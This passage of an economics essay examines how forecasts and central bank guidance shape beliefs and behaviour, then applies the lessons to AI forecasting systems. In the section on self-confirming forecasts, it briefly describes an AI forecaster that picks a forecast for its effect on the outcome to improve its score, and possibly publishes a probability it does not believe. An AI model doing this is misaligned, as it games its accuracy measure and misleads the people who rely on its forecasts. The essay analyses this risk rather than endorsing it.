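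Unlike Thailand in 1997, Switzerland was holding its currency down, so the Swiss National Bank could create as many francs as it needed. But it had to keep creating them, and in 2012 it bought foreign currency worth about 188 billion francs, mostly before the ECB announced the terms of OMT. It bought none in 2013, so Draghi's promise probably made the Swiss promise easier to keep.

In late 2014 investors expected the ECB to start buying bonds on a large scale, and the euro fell against the dollar. To keep the euro at 1.20 francs, the Swiss National Bank would have had to let the franc fall too, and to buy many more euros as they lost value. On 12 January 2015 the bank's vice-president, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said that the floor had to remain the cornerstone of its policy. On 15 January the bank dropped it. The euro briefly fell below 0.90 francs and ended the day at around one franc. The bank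 lost about 50 billion francs in the first half of the year, mainly on its foreign currency.

Danthine could hardly have said anything else. If the bank had hinted that it would drop the floor, everyone holding euros would have tried to sell them to the bank at 1.20 francs before it did. A central bank that intends to drop such a promise has to defend it until the last moment, so people learn little from its assurances.

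### What makes a backstop work

The ECB, the Fed and the Swiss National Bank could all create the money they promised to spend, but a central bank that can keep spending may still choose to stop. The Swiss National Bank stopped because it no longer thought the purchases were worth the risk. The Fed's limit on its purchases did no obvious harm because it was larger than the amount investors seem to have expected the Fed to buy even in a very bad outcome.

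A central bank also needs legal authority to act, or investors must at least expect the courts and the government to allow it. The Fed used emergency powers that required the Treasury's approval, and the Treasury agreed to take the first losses. The ECB's legal position was less secure, because the European treaties forbid it to finance governments directly. Jens Weidmann, the head of Germany's central bank, opposed OMT. In early 2014 Germany's constitutional court said that the programme appeared to exceed the ECB's powers and referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in June 2015. Italian and Spanish yields kept falling while the case was open. The German government's support may have reassured investors.

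The remaining condition is that the borrower can pay, or the price can hold, once the panic stops. In July 2008 Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, asked Congress for the power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed mortgages. He said that if people know you have a bazooka, you may not have to use it. That September the government took over both companies, and eventually put in about $190 billion, because their losses on mortgages were real. The Swiss floor stopped a rush into francs in 2011, but by 2015 it was holding the euro above the price that investors would have paid without it.

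Policymakers often cannot tell during a crisis whether this condition holds. The OMT rules partly deal with this by requiring a government to accept a rescue programme first, which limits its borrowing and the ECB's possible losses. But the government would have to ask for the programme mid-crisis and accept conditions that its voters might reject. No government asked for a programme to qualify for OMT purchases in the euro crisis, so investors never learned whether one would accept the terms, or whether the ECB would refuse to buy the bonds of one that did not.

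## Whether changed expectations change behaviour

Italian and Spanish yields fell on the day Draghi spoke, because listening to central bankers is part of a bond investor's job. Most households and firms do not listen. An announcement can change output or inflation through them only if they hear it, change a belief because of it and act on the new belief, and if their separate actions then add up to a change in the whole economy.

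The first three links multiply. Let h be the share of people who hear the message, b the change in belief among them, and s the change in spending for each point of change in belief. The direct effect on spending is

h × b × s.

If a quarter of households hear a message that lowers their inflation forecasts by 1 percentage point, and each point lowers their spending by 1 per cent, total spending falls by 0.25 per cent. The fourth link is how other people, prices and the central bank then react.

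### Who hears

In August 2020 the Fed said it would aim for inflation of 2 per cent on average, so after a spell below 2 per cent it would let inflation run above 2 for a while. This strategy resembled the price-level target that Eggertsson and Woodford had recommended, and like that target it works best if people expect the period of higher inflation. For *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed American households every day around the announcement. The share who had heard news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within days. Those who had heard the news were no more likely than others to identify the new strategy.

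Few households knew the old strategy either. For *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber asked Americans in 2018 what inflation rate the Fed was trying to achieve in the long run. Fewer than 20 per cent answered 2 per cent, and almost 40 per cent answered 10 per cent or more. Some answers were probably guesses, because this version of the question had no "don't know" option. Candia, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found in *The Inflation Expectations of US Firms* that American managers, who set prices, were also largely uninformed about recent inflation and monetary policy.

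This ignorance may be sensible, because households gain little from following inflation when it is low and steady. But h is then small for most announcements, however well the central bank words them.

### What a message does to beliefs

Researchers can bypass the first link by showing people a message directly. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber did this with nearly 20,000 Americans who scan their shopping for Nielsen, a market research company. Participants forecast inflation for the next 12 months, read one of eight short messages or none at all, and then forecast again. The second question was worded differently, so the researchers compared the change in each group's forecasts with the change among people who had read nothing. The table shows the difference in percentage points for seven of the messages.

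| Message | At once | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year was 2.3 per cent | −1.03 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| The Fed's inflation target is 2 per cent | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| The Fed forecasts inflation of 1.9 per cent | −1.07 | −0.24 | +0.14 |
| The Fed's full policy statement | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A *USA Today* article on the same Fed meeting | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
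| A recent rise in petrol prices | +1.48 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| The population grew by 2 per cent in three years | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

The population figure has no bearing on inflation, so its small effect shows how far people shift their forecasts towards any number they see. One sentence about the target moved forecasts almost as much as the whole policy statement. The petrol message moved forecasts further than any message about the Fed, although petrol makes up only about 5 per cent of a typical household's spending.

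All these effects had largely disappeared within six months, mainly because people forgot. Three months after reading about the target, participants' beliefs about it had moved only slightly towards the truth, and after six months the change was indistinguishable from zero. A central bank that wanted to steer households would have to keep repeating its message. The message might also have less effect when inflation is high. Michael Weber and other economists later compared trials in several countries and found that messages changed forecasts less where inflation had risen, since people there were already paying attention to it.

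The newspaper result matters most in practice. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which well over half of households learn about monetary policy from the news, while only a small minority read anything the central bank publishes. The route that reaches most people was therefore among the weakest in the trial. On average, people with low incomes or little education, who also tended to have the least accurate idea of the Fed's target, did not respond to the article.

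Coibion and colleagues attribute this to distrust of the press, and participants did rate newspapers as less credible than friends, government or even social media. But the two articles used in the study also differed in content from the Fed's statement. The first lowered forecasts by 0.58 points, and the second, which began by reporting that inflation was creeping higher, lowered them by 0.33. Readers of the second may have been responding to that report, though the difference between the two effects is within the margin of error.

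Outside a trial, the tone of the news moves with household beliefs. Ayivodji and colleagues used a language model to label each sentence in more than 50,000 Canadian newspaper articles about monetary policy as positive, negative or neutral, then compared this measure with the Bank of Canada's quarterly household survey from late 2014 to 2023. When the tone was more positive by one standard deviation (a typical-sized change), households' one-year inflation forecasts were about 0.2 points higher than their previous forecasts would suggest, and their wage forecasts were 0.27 points higher. Forecasts of inflation five years ahead showed no clear link to tone.

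This is weaker evidence than a trial. It covers only 36 quarters, including the inflation of 2021–22. The calculation controls for households' previous forecasts but not for inflation itself, so newspapers and households may both have been reacting to a strong economy with rising prices. The significance marks in the table also don't match the probabilities printed beneath them, so it is unclear how reliable some of the estimates are.

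### How far ahead interest-rate news matters

Forward guidance relies on people responding to interest rates years away. *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations* (Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues, 2020) tested this in March 2019 on about 25,000 people in the same Nielsen panel. Some read only the Fed's current and recent policy rates. Others also read its projections for one, two or three years ahead, or for the longer run. All of them estimated current and future interest rates on a 30-year mortgage before and after reading.

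People put a weight of about 20 per cent on the message and 80 per cent on what they already believed, whether the message gave only today's interest rate or also gave rates for years ahead. This fits the models that solve the forward guidance puzzle by limiting how far ahead people think. It also fits a simpler account, in which households assume that interest rates tend to stay where they are and so learn little from the later figures.

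The highest and lowest projected paths that participants read differed by about 0.7 percentage points. If that gap shrinks by a fifth every year, the yearly gaps add up to 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 points, which averages about 0.12 points over 30 years. Investors who understood the announcement would move 30-year mortgage rates by that amount. A household that weighted the message at 20 per cent would change its belief by between 0.02 and 0.03 points, which is roughly what the researchers found. If only a quarter of households heard the announcement, the average change would be well under a hundredth of a point.

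Even this small change did little to the real interest rate, which is what should matter for spending. Participants who read that the Fed's rate was lower than they had thought also tended to lower their inflation forecasts, which offset much of the change. The researchers interpret this as an information effect, in which households assume that the Fed sets low rates when it expects low inflation. Bauer and Swanson's evidence against such an effect came from professional forecasters, so both results may be right.

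A message giving the current mortgage rate worked far better. People who read it gave it a weight of about 98 per cent, also used it to forecast mortgage rates for later years, and hardly changed their inflation forecasts. Communication about the rates that households pay may therefore be more effective than guidance about the Fed's own rate. But the message stated a publicly available fact, and a central bank could not promise a mortgage rate with the same authority because it influences mortgage rates but does not set them. The message's effect also faded faster than the effects of the others.

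### What households do with a new belief

To test the third link, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber tracked the spending of people in their 2018 trial. The trial had assigned the messages at random, so any later difference in spending between the groups must come from the messages. Comparing people who expect high inflation with people who expect low inflation would mislead, because they differ in many other ways. If a message lowered inflation forecasts by 1 point, and its readers then spent 0.9 per cent less than people who had read nothing, each extra point of expected inflation raised spending by 0.9 per cent.

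An inflation forecast one percentage point higher led participants to spend 0.95 per cent more after three months, and 0.86 per cent more after six, on the shopping they scanned, which was mostly food and other everyday goods. In participants' own reports of their total monthly spending, the increase was 1.8 per cent after three months, with a wide margin of error. Theory predicts an increase, since higher expected inflation makes it better to buy now.

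By contrast, each extra percentage point of expected inflation made a household about 1.5 percentage points less likely to buy a car, a house or another expensive item over the next three months. According to the theory, these purchases should respond most strongly to a lower real interest rate, because people can easily bring them forward and often borrow to pay for them.

The trial cannot show which effect is larger in total. Suppose a household spends $3,000 a month on everyday goods and services. A 0.9 per cent rise in that spending adds $81 over three months. A fall of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of a large purchase cancels that out if the average purchase costs $5,400. If the average price is higher, total spending falls. A used car can easily cost more than $5,400.

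Households seem to delay large purchases because they take inflation as a sign of bad times. Participants in the trial thought on average that unemployment was 6.3 per cent. Those who read that it was about 4 per cent lowered their inflation forecasts by 0.33 points. Economists more often expect low unemployment to push wages and prices up.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko ran a trial in the Netherlands with Dimitris Georgarakos and Maarten van Rooij, using a sample about a tenth the size of the American one. Dutch households that raised their inflation forecasts after reading about inflation spent much less on durable goods and became more pessimistic about their own real incomes. The effect on everyday spending was unclear. Both trials found the fall in durable spending, which goes against the theory.

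This is a problem for the promise Krugman wanted from the Bank of Japan. If households hear that prices will rise faster and conclude they will soon be poorer, a promise of inflation may lead them to put off the purchases the central bank most wants them to make.

### What firms do

Firms matter more for inflation because they set the prices. The Bank of Italy regularly surveys firms about their plans and expectations, and it repeatedly gave a randomly chosen group of them the latest inflation figure. In *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele (2020) used this as an experiment that ran for years. Firms whose inflation expectations rose because of the information raised their prices, wanted more credit, and cut employment and capital.

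The price increases are the closest thing in these trials to a self-confirming inflation forecast, because a firm that raises its prices when it expects inflation helps to cause it. The cuts in employment suggest that Italian managers, like households, associated inflation with bad economic times. When the ECB's policy rate was at its effective lower bound, however, firms that expected more inflation raised their prices by more and did not cut jobs. Coibion and colleagues attribute this to stronger demand effects. Firms may have expected the lower real interest rate to make their customers spend more.

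The result on credit is less certain. In *Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions*, Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion matched the same kind of survey with detailed records of firms' borrowing. Firms with higher inflation expectations paid higher interest rates on average and changed the mix of their loans, but did not increase their total demand for loans.

The effect on jobs may not carry over to other countries either. In an earlier trial in New Zealand, by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Saten Kumar, managers who lowered their inflation forecasts later reduced employment and investment, with little effect on prices. Higher expected inflation therefore seems to have gone with more jobs there. A manager's response to inflation depends on what she thinks is causing it, and an inflation figure given without explanation leaves her to guess the cause.

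### Optimism and whole economies

The strongest evidence that forecasts can change a national economy comes from Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems's 2022 study of growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A mission chief leads the IMF's work on each country. Some chiefs are habitually more optimistic than others, and the IMF moves them between countries, so a country with an optimistic chief receives a higher growth forecast for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Beaudry and Willems found that such over-optimism led to economic contractions a few years later.

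The cause appears to be public and private debt. Suppose a government collects 40 per cent of GDP in taxes and plans its spending on a forecast of 4 per cent growth, but growth is 3 per cent. If GDP starts at 100, tax revenue falls short of the plan by 0.4 in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 1.3 in the third. If the government keeps to its spending plans, after three years it will have borrowed an extra 2.5 per cent of its original GDP, and will have to cut spending or raise taxes to correct the mistake. Firms and households that borrow against the same forecast have to cut back too.

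The slope of the feedback function thus depends on when one measures the outcome. Borrowing encouraged by an optimistic forecast can raise growth towards the forecast at first and push it further away later. But mission chiefs also advise governments, and an optimistic chief might recommend a looser budget. In that case, the advice would have done the damage rather than the published forecast. The study shows that optimism at the IMF affects the economy, but is less clear about how.

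Two studies of ordinary people's optimism in the United States disagree. People tend to be more hopeful about the national economy when more of their state's members of Congress belong to the president's party. In a 2019 paper, Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel used this link to isolate optimism that local conditions had not caused, and found that output later grew faster in the more hopeful states.

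Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou also studied partisan optimism. Supporters of the party that wins the White House become more confident about the economy immediately after the election, and the gap between the two sides has widened over the past two decades. But using records of household spending, the three economists found that these swings in confidence had no effect on what people spent.

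The studies may disagree partly because people do not always mean their survey answers literally. Someone who predicts a boom because her party has won may be cheering for her side, and may not rely on that prediction when deciding whether to buy a car. The study of spending tests household behaviour more directly. Benhabib and Spiegel's result could also reflect firms' decisions, which household spending records miss, or help that a president's party sends to friendly states, though they reported that the result survived many checks. Neither study contradicts the trials, in which people changed their forecasts because they had learned a fact.

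For Canada, Ayivodji and colleagues estimate that shifts in the tone of news coverage account for a noticeable share of the ups and downs in output and prices over the following years. This result depends on their assumption that some of the variation in tone reflects only editors' choices, not the economy or the central bank's announcements. They acknowledge that their data do not establish this.

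They also find that the Bank of Canada responded to the tone of the news. In their main estimates, its policy rate was 0.27 to 0.46 points higher when the tone was one standard deviation more positive. Simpler estimates, which ignore the effect of interest rates on the news, showed a clear response for only two of their eight measures of tone. If the bank does raise rates in response to optimism, it offsets part of whatever effect that optimism would otherwise have.

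### When everyone hears at once

A trial measures the difference between people who read a message and people who didn't, so it misses anything that affects both groups equally. If a message made participants spend so much that prices rose or the central bank raised its rate, the comparison group would face the same prices and rate. In practice, a trial with 20,000 people in a country of more than 300 million is too small to change either, and Coibion and colleagues acknowledge that their trial of forward guidance cannot show what would happen if all households responded. Studies that compare states have a similar limitation, because the Fed sets the same policy for every state.

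A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each extra point of expected inflation raises a household's own spending by 0.9 per cent, as in the scanner data. Suppose also that the household spends another 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in everyone else's spending, since other people's spending is its income. If every household expects one more point of inflation, total spending X rises by

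X = 0.9 + 0.5X, so X = 1.8 per cent.

Now let the central bank respond by raising its rate enough to take off 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in spending:

X = 0.9 + 0.5X − X, so X = 0.6 per cent.

The trial would give 0.9 in both cases. An economist needs a model to get from that figure to the effect on the whole economy, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about income and policy. In laboratory economies, experimenters do inform everybody at once, but there are only a handful of participants, and the experimenters decide how the central bank reacts.

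Trials also leave out the effect of knowing that others have heard the same message. Each participant reads it alone at home and has no reason to think that her neighbours or competitors have seen it. In Morris and Shin's model, people follow a public forecast partly because they know that others have seen it too. A trial may therefore understate how closely people would follow a public forecast.

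The effects of a trial and a real announcement differ most when there are several equilibria. Take the bank with 100 depositors from the section on multiple equilibria, where 25 people need their money this year and the others should wait unless about 73 people withdraw. Suppose a researcher sends an alarming message to ten of those who could wait, and all ten withdraw. The bank pays out to 35 people, the other 65 are still right to wait, and the researcher concludes that each message causes one withdrawal. If the same message went to 50 of those who could wait, 75 people would withdraw, and once the remaining 25 understood this, they would withdraw too.

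## What carries over to influential AI forecasters

A message that reaches everyone at once can have effects that don't show up in a trial on a few people. AI forecasters could spread such messages without anyone planning it, because many people can ask the same system the same question. The influence this gives them depends on whether their forecasts are good and whether people act on them.

### The record in 2026

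On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Such systems use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to read the news and estimate probabilities.

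The best human forecasters may not have entered the Cup. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a closer comparison, in which Metaculus tested ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

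The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about the institute's own test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and relies on statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline is a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone. The criticism of ForecastBench is fair, but Metaculus used fresh human forecasts and also found almost no gap. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now seem about as accurate as the best people. The Cup lasts only four months, so it does not test forecasts years ahead.

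### Who acts on AI forecasts

The evidence about users is much thinner, and most of it comes from the companies selling the forecasts. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen says that hedge funds are the quickest to buy. Another startup, Mantic, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. Toby Shevlane, one of its co-founders, thinks AI forecasts are probably already having a small impact on financial markets, because some customers use them when they trade. None of the founders describes a specific decision that a forecast changed.

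Low prices could bring AI forecasts to more people. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while a startup called FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares forecasts from three AI startups with those of experts and Metaculus users in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems, so many people may soon get good forecasts from a program they already use.

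People may still ignore AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause on which his own movement is spending heavily. One answered 1 per cent and the other 2.2 per cent. He had an "uh oh" moment, but decided that such questions were probably outside what these systems are good at, and kept hoping. He noticed the irony, since the essay is about how other people will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts.

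### An AI forecaster beside a central bank

| | Central bank | AI forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A published inflation target | Accuracy, with no declared view of which outcome is better |
| Power over the outcome | Sets the policy rate and can create money | Usually none beyond its influence on users |
| Audience | Everyone sees the same projection at the same time | Each user gets a private answer at any time |
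| Accountability | Press conferences, parliamentary hearings and a public record | Benchmarks that its developer chooses to enter |

A central bank's inflation target gives people a way to judge how it uses its influence. If its forecast of high inflation leads firms to raise prices, critics can say it should have done more to prevent this. An AI forecaster has no such target, so a prediction that had the same effect would just count as accurate.

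Influence is harder to detect when forecasts are given in private conversations. If a million people ask a chatbot about next year's inflation over several months, researchers have no dated announcement to study, and only the company that runs the chatbot knows what answers they got.

### Choosing between self-confirming forecasts

When several forecasts would each come true if people believed them, a rule that rewards only accuracy does not identify which one is best for the people affected. This finding applies fully to AI forecasters whose forecasts can come true in this way.

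In Alexander's treaty example, suppose supporters will give up if a forecast they trust puts the chance of success below 10 per cent. The chance is 1 per cent if they give up and 30 per cent if they keep funding the campaign. A forecast of either 1 per cent or 30 per cent would be correct if published. But the expected squared error is 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for the first and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. A forecaster that took its own influence into account and cared only about its score would publish 1 per cent.

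A forecaster need not work this way. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider an AI system that learned from historical data, which its predictions could not affect. Such a system might learn to match its forecasts to what it expects to happen, without learning to choose forecasts for their effects. They show that it would then settle only on self-confirming forecasts, and that the one it reached would depend on where it started and how it searched. (They had shown earlier that a system which also exploits its influence may do best by publishing a probability that it does not believe.)

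The starting point matters because AI systems rely heavily on *base rates*, the frequency of similar events in the past. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, AI's main advantage is that it can ground almost every part of a forecast in base rates. Major arms treaties are rare, so a system that starts from their base rate will probably put the chance of one below 10 per cent and keep it there. If many people relied on such forecasts, the forecasts would tend to favour whatever has usually happened before.

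Researchers have begun to use language models as subjects in situations with several equilibria. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, described earlier, found that the models follow trends in markets with positive feedback. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) uses them as simulated depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Applying Diamond and Dybvig's model to the bank's real balance sheet gives two possible outcomes. In one, 24 per cent of depositors withdraw early, and in the other, all of them do and the bank recovers only about 93 cents for each dollar of deposits. The simulation adds an explicit account of how depositors come to coordinate, which the theory lacks. Such experiments are better evidence about language models than about people, but the models' behaviour would matter if worried depositors began to ask a chatbot what to do.

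### The same answer in private

Different AI systems often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models, from the GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini families, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 means the errors always move together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

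*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a standard result, from the statistician Leslie Kish, that gives the cost of this similarity. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ, their average contains as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. However many such models one adds, they are never worth more than 1/0.77 = 1.3.

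Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but better models may not make errors less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The problem also occurs outside forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

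Similar answers resemble a public signal, except that people may not know others have received them. Morris and Shin's firms gave a public forecast a weight of 0.8. Suppose each firm instead gets the same forecast privately from an AI system and assumes that its competitors use other sources. The firm then learns nothing special about its competitors' plans from the forecast, so it gives the forecast a weight of 0.5, based on its accuracy alone. The average price still contains half of the AI system's error, because the error is the same for every firm. Errors from independent sources would mostly have cancelled out.

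People may therefore each give an AI forecast the right weight and still be wrong as a group. Overweighting comes back once firms realise that their competitors use the same system. Alexander expects something like this, because an AI forecaster is a standard branded product that everyone can use and cite.

Engstrom's finding about old dots carries over less well, because people can get an updated forecast from an AI system in minutes. But that forecast may contain little new information. Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system predicted the Fed's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its explanation for its April 2026 forecast, the system relied heavily on trackers of market prices. In an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices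 it had access to.

Copying the market does little harm if few traders follow the copy. Suppose a share s of the money in a market follows an AI forecast A, while the rest follows an independent view v, so that the price is

P = (1 − s)v + sA.

If the AI forecast copies the price with a small error e, then A = P + e, and

P = v + e × s/(1 − s).

A forecast error of one point moves the price by a quarter of a point when a fifth of the money follows the forecast, and by four points when four-fifths does. This resembles the hall of mirrors that Warsh fears, with the AI system in place of the Fed.

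Financial authorities have warned about AI-driven herding. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund said that AI could make markets more efficient but also more volatile in times of stress. A month later the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, listed herding among the ways AI could make the financial system more fragile. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. All three were describing what might happen, mainly with trading systems, and their warnings are not evidence that AI forecasts have already caused herding.

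### Influence without an instrument

Draghi's promise worked because the ECB could create euros. An AI system that predicted calm in the Italian bond market could not have backed its prediction that way. Lenders would have had to trust that enough others would follow the prediction, and in experiments by Arifovic and colleagues, large groups of players who were unsure about each other did not follow announcements. For panics, then, the finding that forecasters need the power to back their words in order to have influence should carry over.

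Some owners of AI forecasters do bet on their predictions, which gives them a small instrument. Large bets in a small market can move its price, which other people then read as a forecast. FutureSearch has gained 6 per cent since June on $100,000 it put into Kalshi, an American prediction market. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million there in seven months, but he told Alexander that he could not do it again, because he had already taken the easy money and rivals had arrived with similar systems.

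The household trials, in which people soon forgot the Fed's messages, are a less reliable guide to the influence of AI forecasters. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to buy a car this month gets the forecast while deciding, before they have time to forget it. People in the trials also gave far more weight to the current mortgage rate than to the Fed's projections, so answers about a person's own plans may have more effect than a general forecast. A trial could test this by having a chatbot give people randomly assigned forecasts and tracking what they buy.

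Some outcomes also depend mostly on the people who read the forecast. Alexander expects businesses and investors to ask AI systems how much money a new project will make. If both believe the answer, a low forecast can end the project without the AI doing anything else.

### Scores when people act on forecasts

Dropping a project also removes the evidence on whether the forecast was right. Suppose an AI system gives each of 100 proposed products a 20 per cent chance of success, and the firm drops them all. If 40 would have succeeded, the firm won't find out that the forecasts were too low. The system's record will cover only the products the firm went ahead with, so it may look excellent despite this error.

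A forecast that prompts useful action can also score worse. One question in the summer Cup was whether an outbreak of hantavirus would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Suppose the chance was 60 per cent, and that health officials would act on any forecast above 50 per cent, reducing the chance to 20 per cent. A forecaster who published 60 per cent would have an expected squared error of 0.32. One who published 50 per cent would prompt no action and have an expected squared error of 0.25. The tournament would tend to rank the second forecaster higher, although the first had prevented infections.

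Tournament forecasts probably attract too little attention at present to change most of the outcomes they predict. Their scores are therefore a reasonable measure of accuracy, but they come from questions where the slope of the feedback function is close to zero. A forecaster with good scores gains followers, which may raise the slope. Perdomo showed that this change isn't necessarily detectable from the later record of forecasts and outcomes.

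### Practices that AI forecasters could borrow

Conditional scenarios would solve the hantavirus problem, as they solved the Covid one, and AI systems can produce them in bulk. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to cover, but an AI system could do it at modest cost.

It is less clear whether the answers would be good. About a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement. Even correct conditional forecasts can mislead. If officials act only in severe outbreaks, infections will be higher on average when they act, and a reader could conclude that acting causes infections. The institute is studying how well AI systems distinguish correlation from causation in such forecasts, using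 Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

AI forecasters could also state their assumptions, as central banks do when they publish the interest rates behind their forecasts. They could say whether a forecast allows for people's reaction to it. The persona a model is given is an easy assumption to overlook. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), which cites earlier work showing that language models can match professional forecasters on inflation, gives models the same data and instructions but different personas. One is a forecaster who remembers the inflation of the 1970s, and the other is younger and draws on the calmer decades that followed. If the persona changes the forecast, users need to know which one the system used. But users may overlook even a stated assumption, as many Australians overlooked the condition the Reserve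 Bank attached to its expectation that interest rates would not rise until 2024.

AI forecasters have adopted published track records more fully than any other practice, since tournaments rank them in public. These records cover questions that resolve soon and that the forecast hardly affects, so they are least informative about the influential long-range forecasts that would matter most. Tournament wins are also very visible, so people may trust the records too much, as participants in McMahon and Rholes's experiment did with a central bank's recent accuracy.

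Uncertainty bands may suit AI forecasters better than central banks. Rholes and Petersen found that a band makes people agree less. That is a drawback for a bank that wants to coordinate expectations, but a forecaster without a target isn't trying to do that. Still, a band does not help someone decide what to do. Telling the Future argues that even a single probability is hard to act on, because decision makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

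Consulting several forecasters helps only if they differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested ways to divide five forecasts per question among leading models, and the best division used four models, including two whose predictions were further from the rest. Simply adding more forecasters is less useful. In Metaculus's summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, although some of that gap comes from including weak bots. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found a similar limit in research teams' forecasts of Covid cases. Combining them improved accuracy by 34 per cent, compared with a theoretical 97 per cent if their errors had been independent.

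Agreement between AI systems can therefore be falsely reassuring. When Alexander asked whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, FutureSearch gave a probability of 7 per cent and Preseen 8.8. This encouraged him, as did, to some extent, a human superforecaster's answer of 5 to 10 per cent. But if the two systems' errors are as similar as those in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, together they count as only about 1.1 independent forecasters. Alexander expects prediction markets to settle any disagreements, with hundreds of AI systems betting on each question. Everyone would then see a single market price, and they would have the same reasons to give it too much weight as they have with a central bank's forecast.
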